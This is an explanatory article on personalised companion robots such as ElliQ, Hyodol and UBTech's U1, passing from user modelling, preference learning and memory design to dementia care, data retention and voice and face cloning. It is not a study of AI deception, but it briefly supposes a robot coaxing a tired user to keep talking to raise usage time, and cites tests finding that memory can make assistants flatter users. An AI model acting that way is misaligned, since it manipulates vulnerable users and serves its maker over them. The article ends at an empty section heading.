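# Deception and user-alignment risks of personalised companion robots

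## What a personalised companion robot is

A companion robot is a physical machine whose main job is social contact with a person over weeks or years. Its typical users are older people who live alone, people with dementia, and children, and often someone else has paid for it. A companion robot is personalised if it records one person's habits, moods and preferences and adjusts its behaviour to suit them. Such a robot can be good company, but it can also leave its user with false beliefs about what it is or what it is doing, and it can end up serving its manufacturer, or the relative who bought it, better than it serves the user.

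Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, give the usual definition of a robot as an embodied machine that performs some task, using sensors to take in information about its surroundings and actuators, such as motors, to respond. A robot vacuum cleaner fits this definition. A social robot is one designed for interpersonal contact, and a humanoid is one that looks and behaves like a human being. Humanoids and companion robots are mostly different machines. A chatbot on a phone can keep someone company, but it is not a companion robot because it has no body.

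Some robots are near the border between companion and domestic robots. At a nursing home in Shenzhen, Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, found a wheeled humanoid that chats with residents while it folds clothes and tidies tabletops. This is a domestic robot that can also hold some conversation. The newspaper also found a companion robot there, a small walking robot called Wukong, which listened to an old woman's story, summarised her feelings and offered a few words of comfort.

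### Four robots and their numbers

PARO is a robot shaped like a baby seal. It does not speak, and like Sony's robot dog Aibo, it appeals to people by resembling an animal. Сега's *В Южна Корея хората над 65 години се справят с депресията*, a Bulgarian newspaper report on care robots, lists PARO's users as older people with dementia, veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, and children with various disorders.

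ElliQ, a tabletop robot from the Israeli start-up Intuition Robotics, looks like a small reading lamp beside a tablet and a camera. It tells jokes, proposes games and breathing exercises, and starts conversations every few hours, timed partly by what it has learned of the user's habits. The Indian Express reported in February 2026 that the company had shipped a few thousand to older Americans since 2023, mostly through nonprofits and state health departments. One went to Jan Worrell, 85, who lives alone in Washington State, and a regional nonprofit paid the subscription of about $700 a year. A New York programme has placed more than 800, according to Reporter.gr's *Κούκλες AI κάνουν συντροφιά σε ηλικιωμένους στη Νότια Κορέα*.

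Hyodol is a soft South Korean doll, 38 to 50 centimetres tall, with the voice of a seven-year-old. Its users are 82 years old on average. It welcomes its owner home, sings, reminds her to eat and take her medicine, and says that it loves her. Its conversation comes partly from ChatGPT and partly from scripts that the head of the company, Kim Ji-hee, based on interviews with older people. In June 2026, The Straits Times' *AI dolls bring comfort to lonely seniors in ageing South Korea* reported the company's count of around 14,500 dolls in use. A month earlier, Báo Thanh Hóa's *Hàn Quốc ứng dụng robot AI hỗ trợ chăm sóc người già*, drawing on Al Jazeera, reported a slightly higher company figure of more than 15,000 older users, with about 90% of local governments taking part. State programmes had handed out over 12,000 dolls as of November 2025, Сега reported, while families had bought about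 1,000 at roughly $880 each.

The U1 is the most lifelike of the four, a full-size humanoid with silicone skin that the Shenzhen company UBTech launched on 30 June 2026. It comes in male and female versions and costs between 119,800 and 990,000 yuan (about $17,650 to $138,000), depending on the model, according to ETV Bharat's *UBTech Launches U1 Humanoid Series To Bring Companion Robots Into Homes* (2026). The robot can converse, sit, stand and walk on a flat indoor floor. It cannot use stairs or do housework, according to The Free Press Journal's *This Newly Launched Humanoid Robot Doubles Up As A Personal Companion*. VTC News' *Robot 'soái ca', 'nữ thần' gây sốt tại Trung Quốc* reports that it runs for two to four hours on a charge and that UBTech sells it only to adults.

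Very few U1s can be in people's homes yet. UBTech (2026) claimed 13,361 orders by the day of the launch, but a reservation required only a refundable deposit of 3,000 yuan. The Standard's *Ubtech launches million-dollar bionic humanoid robots, 13,000 units reserved* reported that the company planned to start shipping on 16 September and finish by the end of the year. On 28 September, 杨 (2026), in *独家|仿生机器人交付延期？*, asked UBTech about deliveries. Customer service at its online shop said that the robot was still on presale and none had shipped, but the company said the same morning that deliveries had begun in batches. GeekWeek's *Przełomowy humanoid miał podbić świat. Ruszyły dostawy i jest zaskoczenie*, relaying the Chinese outlet TMTPost, put expected deliveries for 2026 at 1,500 to 2,000 and said that the first buyers were businesses, which use the robots to receive guests and attract customers,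 for instance in car showrooms. Robots used this way are not yet companions in the sense above.

Figures for humanoid robots in general are much larger, but most humanoids on the market are for warehouses and factories. Makers shipped between 13,000 and 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, about 90% of them Chinese, according to VTC News. Eastern Eye reported that Chinese factories made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and that officials expected over 100,000 for the year. Morgan Stanley's forecast for Chinese shipments, reported by ETV Bharat in July, was half that. If UBTech delivers 2,000 U1s this year, they will be less than 2% of the humanoids that Chinese officials expect.

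### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a robot can come to suit its owner. They differ in who starts the change in the robot's behaviour, how the change happens, how far it reaches and how long it lasts.

Customisation means that a person chooses from a fixed set of options, and the choice stands until a person changes it. For example, an 80-year-old widow may have a talking robot that reminds her to take her tablets. She or her daughter customises it by setting the reminder for eight o'clock and picking a slower voice.

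A robot that raises its volume because a widow's radio is loud is adapting. It makes the change itself, but it is responding to the noise in the room. It would do the same for a visiting plumber, so it doesn't need to store any information about the widow.

Over the next month, the robot's software logs that she ignores the reminder on Sundays, when her sister rings, and takes her tablets after the call. It moves the Sunday reminder to half past nine. This is personalisation because the system infers something about one person, keeps it in a record of her that it updates, and acts on it. Engineers call this record a user model.

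All three have drawbacks. Customisation takes effort, and Andriella and colleagues point out that it disadvantages people who lack the skill, time or confidence to change settings, as many 82-year-olds do. Adaptation tends to be based on an average user and can miss the needs of the actual one. Personalisation reduces the user's control. Nobody approved the new Sunday time, and the widow may never learn why it moved. If her sister rang on Sundays only that month, the robot has based the medicine schedule on a false assumption about when she calls.

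Real products mix customisation, adaptation and personalisation, which Andriella and colleagues treat as regions on a continuum. The owner of a U1 can choose its looks and personality traits, which is customisation. UBTech also says the robot estimates its owner's mood from face and voice and softens the conversation when the owner seems stressed. This is adaptation if the robot discards the estimate after the conversation, and personalisation if it stores the estimate in its onboard memory. ElliQ personalises in the full sense because it uses what it remembers about its owner to time and word its approaches.

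When its owner comes home, the Hyodol doll says its best-known line: "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." Kim wrote that greeting in advance, and it contains no information about the woman who hears it. A robot can evidently feel very personal without a user model, so an owner's affection for a robot is poor evidence that it has one.

According to Andriella and colleagues, a robot's model of its user becomes deeper with long acquaintance and broader when the range of topics is open, though a model that covers everything is also harder to keep reliable. A talking companion that stays with someone for years can build a model that is both deep and broad. PARO, which they class among robots with a restricted purpose, can also stay for years, but the range of what it can learn is limited.

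### The parties, and what can go wrong between them

The user of a companion robot, their family and the agency that provides it may want different things from it. A widow might want company, or on some days only the radio, while a daughter who pays for the robot may mostly want to know that her mother has taken her tablets. An agency that pays has its own aims. South Korea recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which people died alone and lay undiscovered for long periods, and its authorities give older people some devices partly to detect signs of these deaths. With the user's prior consent, the maker of the Hyodol robot shares certain recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain with welfare workers.

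The maker needs sales, renewals and usually data. Kim told the news agency AFP, in the Straits Times report, that Hyodol's maker uses voice recordings to train the doll's chatbot, though only internally. A robot can also involve someone who neither uses it nor pays for it. UBTech has promised to donate 100 customised U1s in 2026, and ETV Bharat noted that some versions may reproduce a particular person's face and voice. That person, or the family if the person is dead, also has an interest.

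These interests often coincide. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old whose municipality gave her a Hyodol after a severe depression, says that she never gets hurt with the doll, which is presumably what the municipality hoped for. But Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended it to her, worries that families will visit less if they feel that a device is looking after their parents. The children would then be relieved at the expense of the parent, who would have fewer visits, even though the robot could be working as advertised.

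Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, and a robot can do it through its words, its looks, or its silence about something it is doing. Writers on the subject disagree about whether deception also requires an intention to mislead, which a machine may not have.

User alignment is the degree to which a robot's behaviour serves its user's interests. A robot can be poorly aligned without deceiving anyone, for example by coaxing a tired woman into talking for another hour because its maker measures success by usage time.

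### What a body adds to a screen or a speaker

Phones and smart speakers also offer conversation, for far less money, so it matters whether a body changes anything. The findings are mixed.

The case in favour rests largely on a review. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, gathered 65 experiments, published between 2003 and 2017, that set a physical robot against a weaker form of presence such as a character on a screen. The outcome was purely positive for the physical robot in 63.1% of them and mixed but leaning positive in 15.4%. Another 15.4% showed no difference, and 6.1% went against the robot in whole or in part. People's perception of the agent improved in 43 of the 57 experiments that measured it. On how well people did at a task, 37 results favoured the body, 12 were neutral and three were negative. (The review speaks of 57 experiments here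 too, but its own percentage fits the 52 that these counts add up to.)

The review includes an experiment on influence in which Bainbridge and colleagues had an artificial agent make odd requests, such as throwing books in the trash, during a book-moving task. More people complied when the request came from a robot in the room than from a virtual agent.

That is a respectable body of evidence, but the tally counts results without considering how large the effects are. Of the 65 experiments, 24 had fewer than 30 participants. Most research in the field consisted of short laboratory sessions, and Deng and colleagues observe that the first impression a robot's body makes matters less once people have seen what the robot can do. That impression will probably matter less still with a companion robot that someone uses for years.

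The evidence is mixed on whether a robot's physical presence increases trust. Andriella and colleagues write, citing a single work, that people in healthcare have clearly followed instructions more, trusted more and engaged more with a physical robot than with a tablet. They also cite two comparisons that found no significant difference in trust ratings, one by Van Maris and colleagues between a robot and its virtual counterpart, and one by Kontogiorgos and colleagues between a robot and a smart speaker. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of how machines apologise for mistakes, describes an experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay in which physical presence had no significant effect on trust, though they thought a lack of closeness and interaction with the robot might explain this. The review also describes an experiment by Pei and colleagues in which people trusted a physical robot and a virtual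 one more than a plain map interface, but the researchers reported no direct difference between the two robots.

Trust ratings may not capture how a robot's body affects people. In the smart-speaker comparison, people rated the two devices alike but were more willing to keep using the robot than the speaker after it had failed. Deng and colleagues describe a similar result from Segura and colleagues, whose participants chose the physical robot more often than its virtual double but did not rate it higher. If a body affects what people do more than what they report, a maker who relies on satisfaction surveys will miss that effect.

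Longer studies better reflect how people use a companion robot. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025) compared a robot and a chatbot that each used a language model to lead therapy exercises. Over time, the share of actively engaged answers rose with the robot and fell with the chatbot. The robot's body also affected how people's sharing of feelings and vulnerabilities changed over time, but it had no significant effect on descriptive intimacy, the sharing of facts about oneself. A body does not always help with practical work either. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) compared a humanoid with a simple virtual agent and found that any effect on the time people took was more likely to favour the virtual agent.

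Leyzberg and colleagues found that a physically present, personalised robot tutor produced larger learning gains than personalised tutoring by voice alone or on a screen. Andriella and colleagues argue from findings like this that a body makes personalised behaviour harder to overlook and invites people to read intention or care into it, which may build trust and may also make them easier to influence. The argument is plausible, but the tutoring result concerns learning and cannot establish how much influence a companion robot has over a lonely person at home.

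## How a robot builds a profile of its user

Personalisation runs in a loop because, after each change in its behaviour, the robot senses the user's reaction. Andriella and colleagues divide the loop into an input layer (what the robot senses), a modelling layer (what it infers) and an output layer (what it changes), and place it within a six-phase lifecycle. In the design phase, developers decide what the robot may sense, what it may infer and which behaviours it may change. Data collection, modelling and interaction then repeat for as long as the robot is in use. Evaluation checks whether the personalisation is working, and the end-of-life phase deals with the data and learned models when the robot is retired.

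### From sensing to behaviour

Andriella and colleagues sort a robot's inputs into four groups. The first is characteristics that change slowly or not at all, such as a person's first language. The second is behaviours, such as a smile after praise or the time someone usually gets up. The third is how well a person does at a particular task, such as a memory game, and the fourth is explicit feedback, such as "not now" or a change to the settings.

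The software turns these inputs into preferences, profiles and habits. The widow's liking for the radio over quizzes is a preference. A profile holds broader traits, such as her age or how talkative she is. A habit is a recurring pattern, such as her sister's Sunday phone call, that lets the robot predict what the widow will do. Much of this is guesswork, because the signals are ambiguous. If she doesn't answer a question, she may be annoyed or asleep, or she may not have heard it.

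The robot can then adjust what it says, when it speaks, how close it comes, where it looks and how it gestures. ElliQ stands on a table, so it relies mostly on words and timing. According to The Indian Express' *To stay in her home, she let in an AI robot*, ElliQ's software combines what the robot can observe with earlier conversations and learned habits to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely the owner is to respond. If this "availability score" is high, ElliQ starts talking. If it is slightly lower, the robot may only shift on the table, pulse its light or show something on its screen.

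The software then ranks a few dozen health goals, such as drinking enough or staying in touch with people, picks one, and selects personal memories to open the conversation with. Dor Skuler, the company's co-founder, gave the example of ElliQ asking after a stomach ache that had kept its owner awake earlier in the week. In Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), Sandra Cota, a 79-year-old in the Bronx, says that if she tells ElliQ her back hurts, it asks about the pain later.

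A robot can make personal remarks using a much simpler system than this. *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction* (Yang, Vindolet and colleagues, 2023) describes a snack-delivery robot that Lee and colleagues built in 2012. It counted what people ordered and how often they were out, then put the numbers into prepared sentences, such as one telling a customer how many times it had missed her. This strengthened people's rapport and cooperation with the robot.

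The robot adds the owner's response to its record, but the response is not independent evidence about her, because people adjust to how a robot treats them. If the robot always gives the widow the easy version of a memory game, it will never collect evidence that she could manage the hard one.

### Learning preferences from choices

*Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021) divides the technical work into preference learning, which predicts what a person will like from what they have liked before, and behaviour adaptation, which adjusts the robot's actions. Adaptation often uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to favour those that score well on a measure its developers chose.

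Preference learning can start from choices between pairs of options. The software gives each option a number, its utility u, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring A to B follows a logistic curve:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two utilities. It is 0.5 if they are equal, 0.73 if A's utility is higher by 1, and 0.88 if it is higher by 2.

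To learn someone's preferences, the software uses the formula in reverse, estimating utilities from choices. Suppose the robot offers the widow the radio or a quiz on ten evenings, and she picks the radio on eight of them. The difference in utility that best fits her choices is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. If she also picks the quiz over stretching exercises seven times in ten, the quiz's utility is higher than that of the exercises by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The radio's utility must then be 2.233 higher than that of the exercises, and the model predicts that she would choose the radio over the exercises about 90% of the time, although the robot has never offered her that choice.

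This is convenient because no robot can test every pair of options. But ten evenings is a small sample. A woman who chose the radio only 60% of the time in the long run would still choose it on eight or more evenings out of ten about one time in six. The model also assumes that each option has a fixed utility for her, regardless of the time of day or her mood.

### The cold start and the self-confirming profile

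On its first day, a robot has none of its user's choices to learn from, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Andriella and colleagues warn that this can lead a system to rely on stereotypes, so a robot might assume that an 82-year-old is typical for that age until it learns otherwise. Developers can avoid the cold-start problem by asking the family about the user beforehand. They can also start from a model trained on data from other people or simulated users. According to a review by Valentine, Šabanović and colleagues (2026), *From Long-Term HRI to Dementia Care*, nobody has tested these pretrained models with cognitively impaired people.

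Otherwise the robot has to try options and see what happens, and keep trying even those it expects to be unpopular, given its record. To see why, suppose a user would accept a chat 50% of the time and a walk 70% of the time. The robot offers each once, then always offers whichever has the better record.

There is a 30% chance that she refuses the first walk and a 50% chance that she accepts the first chat, so the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The walk then has a record of nought out of one. The chat's record will drift down towards 50%, but it already includes one success and so can never fall to zero. The robot never offers a walk again. For about one user in seven, then, a single refusal, perhaps because it was raining, settles the matter for good, and she accepts half of the robot's offers when she could have been accepting 70% of them. (The true share is a little higher, because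 some of the ties after the first round end the same way.)

A common remedy is the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the robot usually makes the offer with the best record but picks at random a small fraction of the time. Yang and colleagues report that Gordon and colleagues used it in a robot that taught children a second language. If the robot in the example picks at random one time in ten, it offers the neglected walk about once in every 20 suggestions. The walk's record then climbs towards 70% and eventually overtakes the chat's. After that, the robot still offers a chat one time in 20, which lowers the overall acceptance rate from 70% to 69%, but the rule avoids a permanent loss of 20 points.

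A person can easily refuse a walk, but some of a robot's experiments may overstimulate or distress someone with dementia. Kubota and colleagues point out that the robot may therefore need to know how advanced the dementia is, and how much noise and movement the person can tolerate, before it can safely try anything.

A self-confirming profile is also hard to detect from the robot's own data. The robot that only offers chats correctly predicts that the user will accept half of them, so its profile appears accurate. Andriella and colleagues therefore argue that someone outside the system has to check whether the profile still leaves room for the person to behave differently. Researchers have rarely done this. Yang and colleagues found many studies of the benefits of personalisation but very few that looked thoroughly for harm.

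### Memory in robots built on language models

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. To remember its user, a robot that talks using one needs a separate memory store, and its software must add the relevant memories to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The robots in *M2HRI* (2026) could still hold a coherent conversation without long-term memory but came across as impersonal.

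The simplest method is to keep a list of statements about the user and give the model the whole list every time it replies. *PersistBench* (2026) says that many deployed assistants do this and tests them for two side effects. The model can bring up a memory in a conversation where it doesn't belong, and knowing about the user can make it more likely to tell her what she wants to hear. The tests cover software assistants, but a talking robot that works the same way could have the same faults.

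Other systems retrieve stored information only when it is relevant. The robot assistant in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), for example, keeps text files of lasting facts and preferences, along with dated notes of each day's events. Requests first pass through a gateway, and the robot runs its own safety checks, so the stored text does not control the motors directly.

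Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, give an unusually complete account of how such a memory works, in a humanoid robot head called Kim. The software transcribes what the user says and converts each fragment into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that fragments with similar meanings have similar numbers. A language model also rates how pleasant and how agitated the user's emotional state is, and the system stores these ratings with the memory. When the user next speaks, the system fetches three times as many memories as it needs, ranks them, and adds the best to the prompt with an instruction to use them naturally. The ranking score is

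R = 50 × similarity + S

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the memory is in meaning to what the user has just said. S is the memory's strength:

S = [3 × max(0, 1 − 0.1 × days since stored) + 2 × ln(1 + times retrieved) + 1.5 × max(0, 1 − 0.05 × days since last retrieved)] × (1 + 0.5 × emotional intensity)

Suppose the widow told the robot ten days ago, in some distress, that her sister was ill. The emotional intensity is 1, and the robot has retrieved the memory three times, most recently four days ago. The first term has faded to zero, the second is 2.77 and the third is 1.2, so the strength is 3.97 × 1.5, or about 6. If the robot does not retrieve the memory for another month, the third term also fades, but the second does not, so the strength stays at about 4.2 indefinitely. A memory that the robot has used often therefore keeps its advantage, and each further use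 adds to it. This is a mild version of the problem with the chat and the walk, because relevance dominates the score, and a difference of 0.1 in similarity is worth 5 points.

Aschenbrenner and colleagues collected six personal details, such as a favourite comfort food, from each participant. A week later, 43 people watched one video in which the robot, Kim, used those details and one in which it gave generic answers. On a seven-point scale, their rating of the robot's trustworthiness rose from 3.21 with generic answers to 4.09 when it used their details, and warmth rose from 3.07 to 3.91. They rated the robot as about equally disturbing in both videos (4.22 and 4.23).

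This is decent evidence that a few remembered details make a robot seem more trustworthy, which matters because remembering someone's favourite food does not make the robot more reliable. It is weaker evidence that people don't mind a robot's memory. The participants were mostly students, and the researchers had entered the details by hand. The details were also harmless, and the robot never brought up an illness or a quarrel. Even so, participants found both versions slightly disturbing.

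Memory also affects whether a robot seems to be the same character from one day to the next. In *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026) reviewed the prompts of ten robots that use language models and consulted 27 specialists at a workshop. Nine of the ten prompts gave the robot an identity. Only three covered how to adapt to the user, two mentioned privacy, and none set out the limits of what the robot could sense or do. The specialists thought that a prompt alone could not keep a personality steady over months. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the robot also needs an organised memory of past events.

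They also doubted that users can reliably read a robot's personality, since people miss subtle cues. Despite their paper's title, Ashok and colleagues did not measure how often robots change personality or how owners respond. Specialists recognise unexpected changes as a problem, but nobody knows how often they happen in people's homes.

### Dementia and changing preferences

Most preference-learning methods assume that a person's preferences and abilities stay the same. Kubota and colleagues argue that this makes most of them unsuitable for people with dementia. Their lucidity can vary unpredictably, and many become more confused, anxious and agitated late in the day, which carers call sundowning.

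Suppose the widow develops dementia. In the mornings, when she is alert, she picks the quiz over the radio eight times in ten. In the evenings, when she is tired and muddled, she picks the radio eight times in ten. A robot that fits the logistic model to all these choices together will find that she picks each half the time and estimate no difference in utility, as if she had no preference. It will then start a quiz on many evenings, when she is least able to cope with one. Separate utilities for morning and evening would solve this, but the robot would need more data to estimate them, and Valentine and colleagues note that data from people with cognitive impairment tend to be sparser and noisier than other people's.

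A user's decline over years is harder to handle. Spoken reminders can help someone with early dementia, but Kubota and colleagues write that such reminders do not work in the late stages. Their Spoonbot, a tabletop robot for people who have trouble eating, uses mimicry and favourite music instead of instructions. A long record of which reminders used to work could then be worse than no record, because the robot would keep giving reminders that no longer help.

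Valentine and colleagues searched for a robot that tracks this decline and adjusts to it from one session to the next, and found no published example. They sorted the existing robots by the information each stores about its user.

| What the robot keeps | Examples in Valentine and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual | PARO; Jibo, in older adults' homes for up to a year |
| A fixed profile, written beforehand | MARIO, with music and memories from the user's past; RoBoHoN, in homes for up to six months |
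| What it learns in a session, but not afterwards | CARESSER, which learned from therapists how to help each patient |
| A record that it updates between sessions | A six-month pilot by Tapus and colleagues; Nadine, which had a memory of conversations over 29 sessions with care-home residents |

ORCATECH, an American programme, put sensors in more than 250 homes for three to five years and detected decline one to two years before a clinical diagnosis. A companion robot with the same ability could hold evidence of its owner's dementia before she or her doctor knew of it. Valentine and colleagues consider it an open question whom the robot should tell.

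### Harm from a wrong profile

A robot can harm its user by failing to adjust or adjusting in the wrong direction. Kubota and colleagues give the example of self-care instructions that ignore a person's other illnesses. A robot set at the wrong level can also make someone lose confidence in her own mind, and possibly become anxious or depressed. If carers rely on the robot to warn them of agitation, a missed alarm leaves the person in distress, and carers learn to ignore the robot after repeated false alarms. These are mostly reasoned predictions, not records of injuries by companion robots.

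Software that reads expressions usually begins by locating landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the mouth. *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) tested seven such programs on 688 frontal images of 86 older people, 42 of whom had dementia. All seven did worse on the people with dementia. One well-known program placed the landmarks accurately enough in 81.5% of images of healthy people and 61.9% of images of people with dementia. For another, the figures were 91.8% and 70.2%. Retraining on more varied faces, including some from these two groups, improved accuracy for both groups, but a significant gap remained.

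*Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* summarises an earlier comparison by Taati and colleagues that found the same gap, but it used the same 86 people, so it isn't independent confirmation. *AI revolution in healthcare and medicine and the (re-)emergence of inequalities* cites an analysis that found a similar gap for age in general, with emotion-detection software least accurate for older adults.

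The programs that Asgarian and colleagues tested are at least seven years old, and current ones may well be better. Still, the finding is directly relevant to robots that estimate mood from the face, as UBTech says the U1 does. If such a robot misreads a user's pain as calm and stores the result, it will personalise its behaviour as though she were content. Its maker should have to show that the software works on people with dementia before selling the robot for their care.

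### What stays in the record, and for how long

After a year or two, a talking robot's record may include its owner's routine, ailments, moods, friends and family quarrels, along with things the robot has inferred that she never said and might dispute. Anyone who stole the record would learn a great deal about her. Greg Olsen, the head of New York State's Office for the Aging, told CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely* that his office works with a company only after checking that it collects no personal or medical information. This is hard to reconcile with a robot that remembers a user's bad back and, as Origo reports, lets people track their weight and blood pressure. Olsen may have meant something narrower, such as formal medical records, but a user who took his assurance literally would be mistaken.

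Keeping everything also makes a robot worse at its job. Suppose the widow's sister, who rings every Sunday, dies. Unless the software retires its entry about those calls, the robot may ask the widow on Sunday morning whether her sister has called yet. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) presents Memora, a benchmark that tests whether software assistants avoid using memories that later events have made invalid.

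Engineers are now designing robots to forget. Some systems review their memories at fixed intervals, and others whenever they retrieve one. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a robot that keeps plain-language rules about what is worth remembering and revises them when the user gives feedback. The system in *Selective Forgetting* (2026) stores memories as a network of linked items and removes the obsolete or little-used ones, along with their links. But a memory the software rarely uses can still matter to the owner. A woman may mention her late husband's name only once a year and still want the robot to know it.

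Forgetting in this sense also doesn't delete anything. Kim's scoring formula can rank an old memory lower, but the memory stays in the database. Copies can exist elsewhere too, because although Kim's database is local, the system sends each fragment of conversation to an OpenAI service to turn it into numbers. And if a maker has trained its chatbot on users' recordings, as Hyodol's has, deleting the recordings does not remove what the chatbot learned from them. A separate field called machine unlearning works on how to remove it.

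Andriella and colleagues say that retiring a robot, the final phase of its lifecycle, should include deleting or archiving the data and the learned models, respecting any withdrawal of consent, and supporting people who have become attached to it. They also warn against reusing a model for someone else. If an agency passed the widow's robot on without resetting it, the next client could get her Sunday timetable, and the robot would treat that client according to assumptions that nobody had checked were true of them.

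After the owner dies, she can no longer say what should happen to the robot's record of her. Her daughter might want to keep it as a memento, or might find complaints about herself that her mother never meant her to hear. Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, asked what should happen to robots and the secrets stored in them after a death. Clara Xie, a doctoral student in computer science, replied, "We don't know the answers." She is putting the question to older people in a study at the University of Manitoba.

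## How a robot is made to resemble a particular person

To imitate a specific person, a robot needs material about somebody other than its user, such as the user's daughter, doctor or late husband. It can copy that person's voice, face and body, way of speaking, and memories. Voice copying is by far the most advanced of these, and one company offers it for as little as $5 a month. Robots that combine all four exist mainly in announcements.

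### Voice

Voice-cloning software uses a recording of a person to produce speech in which they seem to read a given text aloud. One method is to train a model on recordings of the speaker. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) collected at least an hour of speech from each of four newsreaders to do this in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*

"Zero-shot" systems skip that training. They typically turn a short recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and a model already trained on many other speakers uses those numbers to generate speech from any text. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) reports that a few seconds of speech are enough, which a voicemail greeting can supply. It also reports that clones were easier to understand than human voices in noisy surroundings, which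 might suit a user who has trouble following conversation.

A voice clone can sound human without sounding like the person it copies, and *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) treats these as separate questions. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested both, using clones of 220 speakers from the commercial service ElevenLabs. For the first question, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%.

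Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made each voice clone from about four minutes of speech. Fifty listeners in Britain labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that could be chance. In a repeat with fifty more people, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings, which favoured the clones because listeners in other studies have used breathing as a clue.

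Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 other listeners and, without mentioning AI, asked whether the same person was speaking in both. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question about 100 public figures who speak American English.

| What listeners heard | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (average) |
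|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83.3% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 11.1% | 26% |

The results of the two tests are closer than they look. Tang and Groh's listeners were also less willing to match two real recordings of one speaker, probably because each speaker's recordings came from different occasions. When both clips came from the same recording, 91% of the answers were "same". On a rough scale where two different speakers score 0 and one real speaker heard twice scores 100, the cheap clone scores 81 in the first test and 77 in the second.

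Most of these listeners did not know the speakers, whereas the user of a companion robot would know the voice well. *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect relatives to notice more. But in one of 12 listening studies reviewed by Gohsen and colleagues, Barnekow and colleagues cloned a professor whom the listeners knew, and the listeners identified the clone correctly only 37% of the time. Accuracy across the 12 studies was commonly between 60% and 80%. Barnekow's listeners could choose from five answers, including "no idea", so the 37% is not directly comparable with a coin toss. They also knew the professor's voice only as students know it from lectures, and none of these tests included anyone who knew the speaker's voice as well as a wife of fifty years knows her husband's.

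The evidence on age is also thin. According to Gohsen and colleagues' review, Müller and colleagues found that older listeners were worse at spotting voice clones. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of age, but their oldest listener was 77, and the average Hyodol owner is 82. It is also unclear whether people can learn to spot clones better. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices without improving their answers, but another study in the review found that training helped.

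Cloning can also weaken an accent. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), participants heard clones of their own voices from two services, ElevenLabs and Speechify. ElevenLabs reproduced every accent in the study better, and some participants found Speechify's clones polished but lacking in accent. A robot using a clone of a mother's voice might therefore lack the accent by which her son would recognise her.

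All these findings come from recorded clips, with no robot in the room.

### Face and body

To copy a face, a maker needs photographs or a scan, from which software can build a three-dimensional model. The maker must then reproduce the model in silicone over a machine that moves.

UBTech's U1 comes in two standard bodies, a 183-centimetre male and a 168-centimetre female, according to The Free Press Journal. Humanoid.guide's *UBTech prices U1 humanoid companion from about $17,600* reports that buyers of the more expensive versions can have the face, hair and outfit made to resemble a loved one or a celebrity. This copies only the person's looks, and perhaps not their height, since a copy of a 150-centimetre woman would presumably need a body that UBTech does not list.

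UBTech's promise to copy a whole person applies to the 100 robots it has said it will donate. TechRadar's *UBTech lanzó su primer robot humanoide Ultra-Bionic de tamaño real* (2026) quotes a statement that these will combine 3D facial reconstruction, a copied voice and long-term memory to recreate specific individuals. Dias (2026), in *China constrói robô ultrarrealista que pode replicar uma pessoa*, presents this as something UBTech intends to do. Ulanoff (2026), in *UBTech just introduced its first full-size Ultra-Bionic humanoid robot*, wrote the day after the launch that the U1 "could eventually" look like a lost loved one. None of these reports describes a finished copy of a real person or a test of whether the person's family recognised it.

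Movement is probably harder to copy than a still face. Dias reports UBTech's claim that the U1's lips stay within 20 milliseconds of its speech, but TechRadar's reviewer thought the robots at the launch looked slightly plastic and walked clumsily. Dias also describes an experiment with images that changed gradually between robot and human. The results suggested that a mismatch between looks and behaviour makes a figure feel less familiar.

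Conversation can make up for some of this. In another study that Dias describes, 68 people talked freely with Nadine, a humanlike robot. Afterwards they rated it more likeable and less eerie, and whether they wanted to talk to it again depended more on the quality of the conversation than on its looks. However, they were not comparing Nadine with someone they loved, whereas a daughter looking at a copy of her mother would notice how it differs from her.

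### Manner of speaking and shared memories

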